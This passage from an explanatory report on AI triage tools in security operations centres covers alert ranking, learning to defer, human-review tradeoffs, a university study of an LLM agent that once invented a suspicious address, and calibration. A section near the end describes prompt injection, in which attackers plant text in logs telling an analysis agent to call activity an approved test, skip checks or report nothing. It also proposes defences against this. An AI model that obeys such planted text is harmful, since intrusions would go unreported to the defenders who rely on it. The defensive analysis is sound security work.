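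Attackers who know about the ranking could leave long gaps between steps or set off noisy alerts elsewhere as a decoy. Uetz and colleagues think evasion is harder than it sounds, because a single step often triggers several rules at once. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network, and the attack in it was simulated. No analysts took part in the evaluation. The method needs very little computing power, scoring 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop processor. Uetz and colleagues reasonably want anyone proposing a system that needs more, such as an LLM, to show that it does better.

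Microsoft has tested ranking on a far larger scale. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the ranking behind Queue Assistant, a feature of Microsoft Defender. It borrows its arithmetic from search engines. The system treats each incident as a collection of labels, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and whether an important server is involved. A label that is rare across all customers counts for more, in proportion to

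log((*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and *n* the number that carry the label. A label found in one incident in 1,000 therefore counts about ten times as much as one found in every second incident. Repeats of a label add less and less. Microsoft's security researchers can also multiply a label's weight by anything from 0.1 to 2, mostly to hold down labels that are rare but unimportant. The incident's score is the sum, so the screen can show analysts exactly which labels contributed most.

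Security experts reviewed the entire queues of 1,000 customer organisations, without seeing the system's scores, and picked out the incidents that deserved attention first. Of the system's top ten, 92.8% were also in the experts' top ten, against 52.1% for severity order and 13.7% for order of arrival. Microsoft calls this precision, but it measures agreement with experts about urgency, not the share of incidents that were malicious. Because both lists are the same length, the system's top ten also missed 7.2% of the experts' choices. Agreement was 78.6% before Microsoft's researchers adjusted the weights and limited how many rare labels one alert could contribute. If the experts shared those researchers' views about what matters, some of the improvement reflects those shared views.

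Freitas and colleagues also found that, after the launch, analysts opened the alert details of 5.8% more incidents in the new top ten than in a top ten ranked by severity, and viewed such details 17.5% more often in total. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the ranking chose better incidents, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top. They also didn't measure how often a real attack ended up far down the list.

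### Grouping related alerts into one incident

Grouping works because one cause often produces many alerts. Suppose 400 alerts in a month are for new administrator accounts. In 390 cases the same maintenance program ran just beforehand, and in the other 10 there was a burst of failed logins. An analyst who reads a few examples from each group can resolve all 400.

DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, automates this. For each alert, a neural network analyses the events that preceded it on the same device and identifies which matter most in explaining it. The system then clusters alerts whose important preceding events are similar. Analysts label each cluster instead of each alert, and later alerts that resemble the cluster receive its label automatically. According to Ndichu and colleagues, DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% on real enterprise data and underestimated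 the risk less than 0.001% of the time.

That miss rate is excellent if it is a share of dangerous alerts alone. If it is a share of all alerts, the misses could still include a good part of the real attacks where these are rare. At the NCSA, for example, 0.001% of 14.4 million alerts would be 144, while only 1,114 were tied to successful attacks.

When alerts are grouped into clusters, a wrong label does more damage than an ordinary triage error because it applies to every alert in the cluster. The system also needs time to collect examples before it is useful, and in principle an attacker could insert events that make an intrusion look like part of a harmless group. Grouping can also lose detail, as Zeek's scan summaries did at the NCSA.

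Other researchers group alerts by cause. They build a graph from a computer's records of which program started which process and opened which file, then trace an alert backwards and forwards through it. These graphs become very large. A system called DEPCOMM shrinks them by 97.5%, but its summaries can obscure rare attack paths. Recording the data also uses computing power, about 7–8% of each machine's processor with a system called WATSON. Most of the leading studies use the same family of datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, so it is uncertain how well their methods work elsewhere.

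### How few systems have faced a working SOC

Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence behind the 87 core studies in their survey. Tier 1 means real SOC data or operational use, tier 2 means public benchmarks or simulations with explicit attack scenarios, and tier 3 means limited or synthetic data. Nine studies reached tier 1.

| Purpose | Core studies | In tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 11 | 5 |
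| Ranking and triage | 26 | 2 |
| Grouping and reconstructing attacks | 30 | 0 |
| Help from LLMs | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 9 |

The survey counts DeepCASE as a filter, so it lists no studies under grouping. Only six of its nine studies are peer-reviewed tests of an intervention. The other three are the NCSA measurement, which tested no tool, and two studies of LLM assistants, one a vendor's evaluation of its own product and the other a preprint from a single organisation. Four of the six share authors with the survey, although uninvolved colleagues graded them. The two from other groups are DeepCASE and a 2024 study of queue management by Ghadermazi and colleagues.

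The survey's search closed in April 2026 and its core set did not include AACT, so the current count would be slightly higher. The more serious gap is that only one of the 87 studies documented a test in more than one environment. A model may learn that alerts from one machine are always harmless because that machine runs the organisation's vulnerability scanner, when the same pattern in another organisation could come from an intruder.

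### Learning to defer

A filter with a single threshold doesn't account for how good the analyst is. Learning to defer does, by handing over a case when the system's expected loss from error is higher than the analyst's. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), an overview of ways to combine human and machine decisions, gives a formula that adds up the machine's loss on each case it decides and the person's loss on each case it hands over. Training looks for the division of cases with the lowest total.

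An invented example shows how this works for alerts. A missed attack costs 100 hours of work, a wrong action such as suspending an innocent account costs one hour, and a review takes 10 minutes. The analyst recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly acts on 5% of harmless alerts. If *q* is the chance that an alert is real, the expected costs in minutes are:

- the tool closes the alert: 6,000*q*
- the tool acts on the alert: 60(1 − *q*)
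- the analyst decides: 600*q* + 3(1 − *q*) + 10

The tool should choose the option with the least expected harm. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for an action, such as disconnecting a hospital's laboratory, that does as much harm as a missed attack when it is wrong.

| Cost of a wrong action | Tool closes alone | Analyst decides | Tool acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | *q* below 0.24% | 0.24% to 7.2% | *q* above 7.2% |
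| 100 hours | *q* below 5.4% | 5.4% to 90% | *q* above 90% |

When wrong actions are cheap, the tool should act without asking even on alerts that are probably false, because an analyst would wave through one attack in ten. When they are expensive, most of the range belongs to the analyst. (The lower limit rises as well, because the analyst would also sometimes cut off the laboratory by mistake.)

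If *q* is overconfident, the rule sends the wrong cases to the analyst. The rule also needs analysts' error rates, which few SOCs know, let alone how those rates change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses that problem by giving the system a running record of the person's recent results, so that it can hand over fewer cases when the person's accuracy drops. The paper's motivating examples come from fields such as radiology and aviation rather than security.

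Reviewers also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tests its method in a setup common in fraud detection, where one model raises alerts and people review only those. A second model then allocates the alerts within the reviewers' capacity. By the same logic, a SOC that can't review every alert between 0.24% and 7.2% would review the ones where an analyst saves the most.

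*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for SOCs called L2DHF. One model gives each alert a priority. The system then compares the alert with those analysts have already judged, and reuses the analyst's verdict if it finds a match. For the rest, a second model either accepts the priority or passes the alert to an analyst. The second model trains on the analysts' answers, and should learn over time which priorities are likely to be wrong.

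The researchers report that accuracy on critical alerts was 13–16% higher than that of the comparison systems on one public dataset and 60–67% higher on another. They also report that the system passed 37% fewer alerts to analysts on the first dataset. However, Ndichu and colleagues put the study in their lowest tier because the "human feedback" was simulated. They also note that the accuracy measure is non-standard. The datasets contain network traffic labelled as attack or normal, not alerts that analysts had judged. Real analysts sometimes make mistakes, and the store of past verdicts would copy each mistake to every matching alert.

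Analysts' answers can also improve the system. *Boosting Cyber Resilience with Human-in-the-loop AI* (Dán, 2024) presents methods that keep a running estimate of how far an attacker has got and ask the analyst to inspect the alert that would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. An alert that is almost certainly real may therefore wait, because confirming it adds little. The methods allow for analysts' mistakes, and in simulations two analysts with different levels of skill did better than two with the same level. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers who wrote the survey, uses a similar idea to keep an existing filter up to date. When the filter's scores begin to shift, the system asks analysts to label some of the alerts nearest the threshold and some of the highest-scoring ones. The researchers tested it on two public benchmarks.

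### How much should people review?

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) express the division of work between people and AI as a formula and conclude that having people review every flagged alert is not the best policy for detecting attacks.

Their model has three detectors and flags an event if any of them fires. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks, which is *P_D*, and 14.3% of harmless events, *P_F*. People review a random share *p* of the flags, and the system acts by itself on the others. A reviewer confirms a share *d_H* of the real attacks and, by mistake, a share *f_H* of the harmless events. The results are then

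detection = *P_D*[*p*·*d_H* + (1 − *p*)]

false alarms = *P_F*[*p*·*f_H* + (1 − *p*)].

The first term in each bracket is the reviewed share, reduced by the reviewer's decisions, and the second is the share that goes straight to action. The researchers set *d_H* at 0.90 and *f_H* at 0.05. Increasing the share of flags that people review from 12% to 100% lowers the false-alarm rate from 0.126 to 0.007, but it also lowers detection from 0.971 to 0.885.

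In this model, review can only lower the detection rate, because reviewers can reject flags but not add them. The formula leaves out the possibility that an analyst in a real SOC, while investigating one infected computer, may find a second that no detector noticed.

The two rates are also hard to compare, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. The researchers assume a base rate of 2%, which gives these figures for 100,000 events, 2,000 of them attacks:

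| Share of flags reviewed | Attacks missed | Harmless events acted on | Precision of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 14,014 | 12% |
| 12% | 56 | 12,416 | 14% |
| 25% | 81 | 10,686 | 15% |
| All | 229 | 701 | 72% |

Acting on every flag means about seven wrong actions for each right one. Few organisations would tolerate that if an action meant suspending an account. Full review prevents 13,313 wrong actions but lets through 197 more attacks. Leaving aside analysts' time, it is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as harmful as a wrong action. At the 0.01% base rate used in the first section's worked example, that break-even figure rises to about 13,800. The case against full review depends heavily on attacks being as common as the model assumes.

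Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas don't support their claim that the best share to review lies somewhere between none and all. Both formulas are linear in *p*, so each additional review adds the same number of missed attacks and prevents the same number of wrong actions as the one before. If the costs are constant, the best share is therefore either zero or as much as the staff can manage, and it jumps from one to the other when the cost of a missed attack crosses the break-even point.

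Reviewing some but not all of the flags can be the best choice only if some reviews are worth more than others. The tool's own score can identify those reviews. Suppose 1,600 of the 15,982 flags have high scores and 1,500 of those are real attacks, while only 468 of the remaining 14,382 are.

| What people review | Attacks missed | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 14,014 |
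| 1,600 flags at random | 52 | 12,681 |
| The 1,600 highest-scoring flags | 182 | 13,919 |
| The 14,382 other flags | 79 | 796 |
| Everything | 229 | 701 |

Reviewing only the lower-scoring flags misses 150 fewer attacks than reviewing everything, but leads to 95 more wrong actions. For many plausible weightings of these two errors, it is better than reviewing everything or nothing. The paper suggests that reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would generally improve on random review, but in its own model this leads to more missed attacks and more wrong actions, because the system would act on those alerts anyway and a reviewer mostly adds the risk of rejecting a real one.

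The advice reverses if nothing happens to a flag until someone reviews it, as with a human in the loop. Detection is then *P_D*·*p*·*d_H*, which rises from 10.6% when people review 12% of flags to 88.6% when they review all of them. Reviewing more flags always catches more attacks, and analysts should start at the top of the list. A SOC needs to know what its tools do with unreviewed alerts before deciding which ones people should read.

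The best amount of review could also lie in between if errors do more harm as they accumulate and reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows. A help desk can restore 20 wrongly suspended accounts in a day, but not 2,000, so the first few reviews that reduce the number may be the most valuable. Reviewing all 15,982 flags at 10 minutes each would take 2,664 hours, and analysts who rush are unlikely to keep recognising nine attacks in ten. The model assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate however heavy the load. Aljumaily and colleagues list this among its limits, along with the assumptions that the detectors err independently and that automatic actions always succeed. They chose the parameters for illustration and used no data from a real SOC.

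## Gathering evidence and drafting the report

Most of an analyst's work on an alert is fetching information. The analyst looks up an address in one system, copies the answer into another, and waits before judging whether the alert indicates an attack. Two doctoral students who worked shifts in a university SOC found that this judgement took a small fraction of the time spent on each ticket, the record in which a SOC tracks an alert and its outcome. Their team built an LLM agent that fetches the information and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works and what analysts did with it. Several companies sell similar agents but publish little about them beyond marketing material.

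### How an LLM agent investigates an alert

One of the university's tickets shows what the agent has to find out. A computer on the network had connected to a web address created with Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Students use it for their own projects, and attackers use it to send commands to machines they have infected. The agent works through a ticket like this in a loop:

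1. It reads the ticket and picks out the network addresses and the time.
2. The LLM chooses a query by naming a tool and an input, for example a service that rates the reputation of outside addresses.
3. Ordinary software checks that the request is valid, runs it and adds the result to the text that the LLM reads next.
4. The LLM reads the result and chooses another query. It may search the SIEM for the internal address that made the connection, then look up which device held that address at the time, then find out who registered the device.
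5. When it has enough information, it drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.

Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The LLM chooses queries as it goes, because each one depends on the alert and the previous answer. Each step can prevent an operator error or introduce a new one.

| Step | Error it can prevent | Error it can add |
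|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Overlooking a detail | Treating background information as a finding |
| Choose a query | Skipping a routine check | Leaving out a log that matters |
| Run the query | Copying an address or time wrongly | Giving a tool the wrong kind of input |
| Read the result | Losing track of facts spread over several screens | Taking an empty result as proof that nothing happened |
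| Draft the report | Leaving out evidence or giving weak reasons | Inventing a detail, or telling a fluent but wrong story |

The benefits in the middle column follow from the design. Banstola and colleagues did not count analysts' errors with and without the agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their transcripts contain examples of the errors in the right-hand column. On four tickets an analyst told the agent it had missed a step. Another analyst noticed that a search had found nothing because the agent had looked in only one set of logs.

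Some of these errors are much easier to see than others. The agent made two invalid requests, one of which gave a network address to a tool that accepts only domain names. The software rejected both, and the record showed the failures. But searching the wrong log produces no error message, and a report of "no matching events" looks the same whether or not the search was thorough.

### Asking questions and summarising incidents

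Many analysts first used LLMs through a chat window, which meant they had to gather the evidence themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. One of the researchers also works for eSentire, and most of the others work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

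The analysts mainly used the LLM to understand technical material and polish their writing. According to Thurner and colleagues, who cite the study, 93% of the queries matched established cybersecurity competencies, and 31% were about understanding a command. A typical use would be to paste in an obscure command that had run on a customer's computer and ask what it does. CSIRO reports that analysts preferred to get evidence and context and make their own decisions. SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs* reports that the analysts, who worked in Ireland and Canada, kept the key judgement calls for themselves.

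On average, each analyst queried the LLM only about seven times a month. Chat logs also cannot show whether the answers were right or whether they improved the analysts' decisions. An analyst who accepts a wrong explanation of a command may well close the alert wrongly, even without asking the LLM for a verdict.

Writing up an incident is a second common use. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries the LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the LLM wrote summaries together, the work took less effort, and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

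Omissions are probably harder to fix by review than false statements. Reviewers can check each statement in a summary against the logs, but a missing fact gives them no statement to check. Someone who already knows the incident may notice the gap, while a manager who reads only the summary will not. Better readability does not help, since a well-written summary looks complete even when facts are missing.

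### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The South Florida study goes further than either of these because the LLM gathered the evidence itself, on live alerts. Researchers from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida spent about 14 months inside the SOC of a large university. The SOC had two full-time analysts, two managers and 10 to 20 student analysts, who mostly did first-level triage for 10 to 20 hours a week. Two doctoral students from the research team joined as ordinary analysts, learned the routine and built an LLM agent around it. They used it on their own tickets first, then offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months of the study.

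The agent used a model of about 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, running on a single machine inside the SOC, so no outside AI company received the university's data. The agent could call only a fixed set of read-only functions. It could look up a record or search a log, but could not close a ticket, suspend an account or change any system, so a human stayed in the loop for every decision.

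At first, colleagues ran only three tickets through the agent in more than four weeks, although the information it gave them was correct. Analysts were used to attaching screenshots of each lookup to their reports, but the agent gave them text. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, so the agent saved that analyst no work. The researchers then changed the software so that each lookup also opened the relevant web page and took a screenshot. The model handled only text and could not have produced the screenshot itself, so analysts could see at a glance that the lookup had happened.

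After that change on 28 May 2026, use grew from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 90% of the later tickets. The screenshots probably explain much of the growth, but the comparison is weak because only three tickets came before the change, and the researchers were still improving the report layout and helping analysts write their own instructions for the agent.

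The main results cover 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of them. On 98 tickets (91%), the analyst reused some or all of the agent's text in the closing report, including 35 where it was kept essentially word for word. The researchers also scored how much of each draft survived, and the median was 96.7%. However, a report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because it described the same incident with the same addresses.

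Analysts accepted the agent's judgement less often than its text. Their verdict matched the draft on 72 tickets (67%), and they kept the agent's recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34 they deleted the recommended action and took no action, but on most of these they kept nearly all of the evidence.

### Where analysts and the agent disagreed

The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct the full comparison of verdicts.

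| Agent's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The two verdicts were opposite on seven tickets. Each time, the agent had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers judged one of the seven to be a clear error by the agent.

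That ticket concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless public service for looking up one's own internet address. The alert fired because some password-stealing malware uses such services, and it linked to a page about one sample of that malware as background. The agent looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer, although it had written in its own draft that it found no matching activity there. It described the malware correctly but wrongly connected it to this computer. A screenshot of the page would have been authentic, but it could not have confirmed that connection.

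The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a signature for malicious traffic. In four of those five, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, so the analysts saw nothing left to do and closed the tickets as benign. The agent had labelled the same cases malicious, which can also be right, because a blocked attack is still an attack. In this SOC, "benign" seems sometimes to have meant that no one needed to act, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of who was correct.

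The agent's most serious fabrication was on a ticket about Cloudflare Tunnel, whose addresses follow a pattern of four ordinary words joined by hyphens. The agent named a specific address of that form as suspicious, but the address appeared neither in the alert nor in any result from its tools. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and an analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. If the analyst had passed it on, colleagues could have spent hours searching for an address that was never involved, or blocked it and wrongly believed they had contained a threat.

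This was the only invented piece of evidence that the researchers recorded in the 108 tickets. Two researchers compared the transcripts with the reports, at first separately, and agreed on over 99% of their coding decisions, so the count is fairly good evidence that outright invention was rare. However, it leaves out wrong conclusions drawn from real evidence, such as the mistaken malware story, which used a real sample from a real page.

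Banstola and colleagues note that reuse does not measure accuracy. The analysts read the draft before they decided, so their agreement is not an independent check. They also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have preferred those they expected it to handle well. An analyst in a hurry will reuse a wrong draft as readily as a right one. Analysts reused the most text when they had written the agent's instructions themselves, with a median of 98.2% against 69.8% under the original instructions. However, these instructions also carry over the analyst's habits, including any check that he or she tends to skip.

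The row for benign drafts deserves the most attention, because it would contain any attack that the agent overlooked and the analyst agreed was benign. Analysts closed all 38 of those tickets as benign, and nobody outside the SOC investigated them again. The agent may well have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But even if a second team had confirmed all 38, the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers sensibly suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

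### How much time the agent saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. The software recorded how long each ticket took with the agent, but the SOC had no record of when analysts started working on a ticket by hand, so the researchers had to ask how long manual work took.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
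|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work done with the agent and understate the saving. The manual times come from memory, and the choice of tickets could bias the comparison in either direction. For A3, the recorded median is about half the estimate for a usual ticket, which fits the claim. For A5, it is more than double the estimate for a routine ticket, which suggests a saving only if most of that analyst's tickets were complex. The upper and lower ends of the 30–50% range are based largely on what the analysts reported in interviews. It is reasonable to believe that the agent saved two of the three analysts some time,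 but the percentage is much less certain, and only a controlled comparison like the one a later section describes could settle it.

A2 said that the agent left more time for looking into a ticket in depth, which could reduce misses. Near the end of the recording period, the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). Analysts who rarely gather evidence by hand may become slower at noticing what the agent left out.

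### Knowledge that no tool can look up

Of the 40 alerts that the agent labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those were Cloudflare Tunnel alerts. Each tunnel alert looked suspicious on its own, but the analysts knew that students on this network often set up tunnels. No system that the agent could search recorded this. The agent's uncertainty was reasonable given its evidence, but analysts still had to supply the missing fact and edit the report.

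Practitioners elsewhere describe the same gap. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from the SOCs of 17 organisations, all with some experience of LLMs. Most rated LLMs as useful and feasible for drafting reports and summarising threat news. They thought that using LLMs to analyse incidents would be valuable but was not yet feasible. One SOC manager said that an LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like an intruder copying files. About half of the participants blamed invented or unreliable output on missing context, and some blamed their own SOC for failing to supply the right data.

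Those judgements are mostly about general-purpose chatbots, some of them more than a year old, and the participants were experts in security, not in LLMs. The South Florida results suggest a narrower conclusion, that even a small model could gather evidence well enough for experienced analysts to sign their names to it, but that its verdicts suffered because it did not know enough about the university. If so, a more capable model would help less than a better record of what is normal in the organisation.

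The participants ranked relying too much on LLMs as a greater risk than LLMs making things up, because overreliance could let a real attack through. One feared that staff would skip the review more and more often until the LLM was in effect making the decisions. Another pointed out that an LLM can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Some thought only experts reliably notice such errors, although others recommended LLMs mainly as a help to juniors. The South Florida SOC avoided that conflict by giving access only to people its managers considered experienced, so its results may not hold for new recruits.

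*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to supply the missing context in a multinational company's SOC. Two doctoral students worked remotely with the analysts for six months to build tools that ran on local models. The project shared two senior researchers and some of its funding with the South Florida study, so the two studies are not independent.

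One of the tools wrote search queries for the SIEM. Its first version could not take in the details of an alert, and it filled its queries with generic or invented values. An invented user name in a query is dangerous because the search will run, find nothing and appear to clear the alert. The researchers added a separate box for pasting in log entries and asked analysts for queries they had used in real investigations. For each new request, the tool retrieved the most relevant of these queries and gave them to the LLM as examples. Analysts then used the tool more often and complained less.

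Another tool drafted reports on the root causes of incidents. Its instructions required the LLM to use only the names and addresses in the evidence, write "Not available in provided data" where a fact was missing, and list gaps and assumptions. When the LLM follows these instructions, readers can see what is missing. Hahn and colleagues did not measure how often it followed them, or how accurate any of the tools were. They observed that analysts treated the output as provisional, checked it against what they knew and used it as a starting point. However, one new recruit reported starting investigations with the root-cause tool to work out how to approach them, and beginners are the least able to tell when the starting point is wrong.

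### Text that attackers plant in the logs

The errors described so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also try to cause them, because attackers write some of the text in a SOC's logs. Anyone who tries to log in chooses the user name that the server records, and anyone who sends an email chooses its subject line. Attackers can also choose file names and the text of requests to a website.

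An LLM might follow an instruction in a user name that an analyst would find odd. It receives the SOC's instructions, the ticket and the log entries as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. An attacker could plant text claiming that the activity is an approved test, or telling the agent to skip a check or report that it found nothing. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

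There is little evidence of how much prompt injection matters in SOCs. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of risks they showed participants, but many raised it themselves. One analyst warned that no reliable defence exists yet. Participants who test their own organisation's security by attacking it were especially worried about LLM tools with wide permissions. These interviews show that participants are concerned, but not how often attackers try prompt injection or succeed. Running the model on the organisation's own hardware keeps data away from AI companies, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, since the planted text arrives with the logs. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an LLM assistant should report its resistance to prompt injection and check what its tools are allowed to do. Banstola and colleagues report no such test of their agent.

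An agent with read-only tools cannot suspend an innocent account or delete a log, even if planted text misleads it. However, a manipulated draft could describe a real intrusion as benign, and the analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues closed every ticket with a benign draft as benign. The paper's claim that a failed run wastes only an investigation is therefore true of the systems the agent can reach, but too optimistic about the analyst's decision. Read-only tools may also send information out. An agent that consults outside websites could, in principle, be led to include an internal name in its query, so a SOC should restrict what those tools accept as well as what they can change.

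Visible raw evidence gives the analyst a chance to catch the manipulation. The South Florida interface shows every query and the unedited reply, so an analyst who opens the reply can see the planted sentence. An instruction to a machine in the middle of a log is itself a strong sign of an attacker. This safeguard depends on analysts reading the replies. They sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, although they may have read the raw replies more often than that. Planted text could also lead the agent to skip the one search that would expose the intruder, leaving the analyst no suspicious record to open. A SOC can reduce that risk by having ordinary software run a minimum set of lookups for each type of alert, regardless of which searches the LLM runs.

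Stored context can prolong the problem. Hahn and colleagues' query tool stored the log entries that analysts pasted in and could retrieve them for later requests. A planted instruction could therefore reach a different analyst weeks later, on an unrelated case. Keeping pasted logs out of the shared store until someone has checked them would prevent this, but the tool would then offer less of the shared experience that the analysts liked.

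## Showing operators the system's confidence and reasons

AI tools that assess alerts often show the analyst a figure such as "87% likely malicious" and a few lines of explanation. Designers include both to help the analyst tell when to rely on the tool and when to check it. A misleading figure, or an explanation that nobody can check, may make this harder.

### What a confidence figure should mean

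A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about one in five of the alerts it rates as 20% likely to be attacks should be real attacks. The table shows a hypothetical tool's record on 1,000 alerts, all of which analysts later investigated fully.

| Stated chance of attack | Alerts | Real attacks | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 4 points |
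| 20% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30 points |
| 95% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 25 points |

This tool is too sure of itself at both ends. Its high figures are too high, and its lowest figure is too low. Researchers usually condense such a table into the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the alerts:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.10.

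An ECE of 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is the worst possible. A tool can have a low ECE and still not help the analyst choose between alerts. For example, a tool that marked all of these alerts "15% likely" would score 0, because 150 of the 1,000 were real.

The average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of case. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that screen text for harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the benign items it wrongly flagged. In a SOC, a model like that would give reliable confidence scores for real attacks and greatly inflated ones for false alarms, which make up most of the queue. The model with the lowest overall ECE in the ranking also missed the most harmful items.

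LLMs will state a confidence if asked, but they generate the number as text, and it may not reflect how often they are right. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs and a specialised decision model on classifying 1,500 emails as phishing or legitimate. The four systems were right on 73–80% of the emails, and their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.16 to 0.22. The ranking among them means little, because they saw only details such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, and the researchers ran each model once. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) also found overconfidence. Code to which LLMs assigned a confidence of 0.8 or more was secure far less than 80% of the time.

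About half of the emails in the phishing test were malicious. Calibration, like precision, does not carry over from such a test to a real queue. If a 90% confidence score is correct when half of all alerts are attacks, the same evidence implies only about an 8% chance of an attack when 1% of alerts are.

A SOC can correct the figures by fitting a curve to its own past alerts, so that the tool above would show "70%" where it used to show "95%". The correction makes the figures match how often the tool is right, but does not change the order of the alerts. Fitting the curve requires known outcomes at every level of confidence, and a SOC has the fewest at the low end, because analysts rarely investigate alerts that a tool has rated harmless. Checking a random sample of closed alerts would supply the missing outcomes.

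### How likely is likely enough?

An analyst who knows the true chance of an attack still has to decide what to do about it. Let *p* be that chance, *c_miss* the cost of closing a real attack, and *c_FA* the cost of investigating a harmless alert. Closing the alert costs *p* × *c_miss* on average, and investigating it costs (1 − *p*) × *c_FA*. Investigating is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *c_FA* ÷ (*c_FA* + *c_miss*).

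If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating an alert is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. An alert shown as "5% likely" is well above it. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, closing 100 such alerts would miss five attacks and do 250 units of harm, while investigating them all would do 95.

The rule assumes that an investigation always reaches the right answer. If analysts recognise only nine attacks in ten, the threshold rises slightly, to 2.2%. Nobody knows the cost of a miss precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. At any cost ratio between 25 and 100, the threshold lies between 1% and 4%, so the 5% alert is still worth investigating.

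With a cost ratio of 50, an analyst should close an alert on the tool's verdict alone only if the tool is more than 98% confident that the alert is harmless and that figure is well calibrated. A 5% chance of an attack is therefore too high to close the alert, though at a glance it sounds low enough. The same alert can look even safer if the tool reports confidence in its verdict instead, as "benign, 95% confident".

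An analyst who applied the 2% threshold to the invented tool's figures would close all 600 alerts marked "1%" and miss 30 attacks, a fifth of the total, even though that row has the smallest gap in the table. The 30-point gap in the "60%" row does no harm at this stage, because those alerts deserve investigation whether the true figure is 60% or 30%. A calibration error matters when it moves an alert across a threshold, which the ECE does not measure.

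High confidence figures matter when the tool can act by itself. In the earlier example of a hospital's laboratory, a tool needed at least 90% confidence to disconnect the laboratory without an operator's approval. The invented tool's "95%" alerts would meet that threshold, and 30 of the 100 disconnections would be mistakes.

A hidden threshold causes a different kind of error. Some tools reduce the probability to a label, and if the label changes from "benign" to "malicious" at 50%, the 5% alert appears as "benign". The analyst cannot tell it from an alert with a 0.01% chance, and cannot see that the cut-off treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. No single cut-off suits every machine. For a spare test laptop, a miss might be five times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 17%. For a server that controls every account in the company, a miss might be 500 times as bad,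 which puts it at 0.2%. A better display would show the probability and the threshold together, for example "5% likely; investigate above 2% on this server".

### A simulation of three displays

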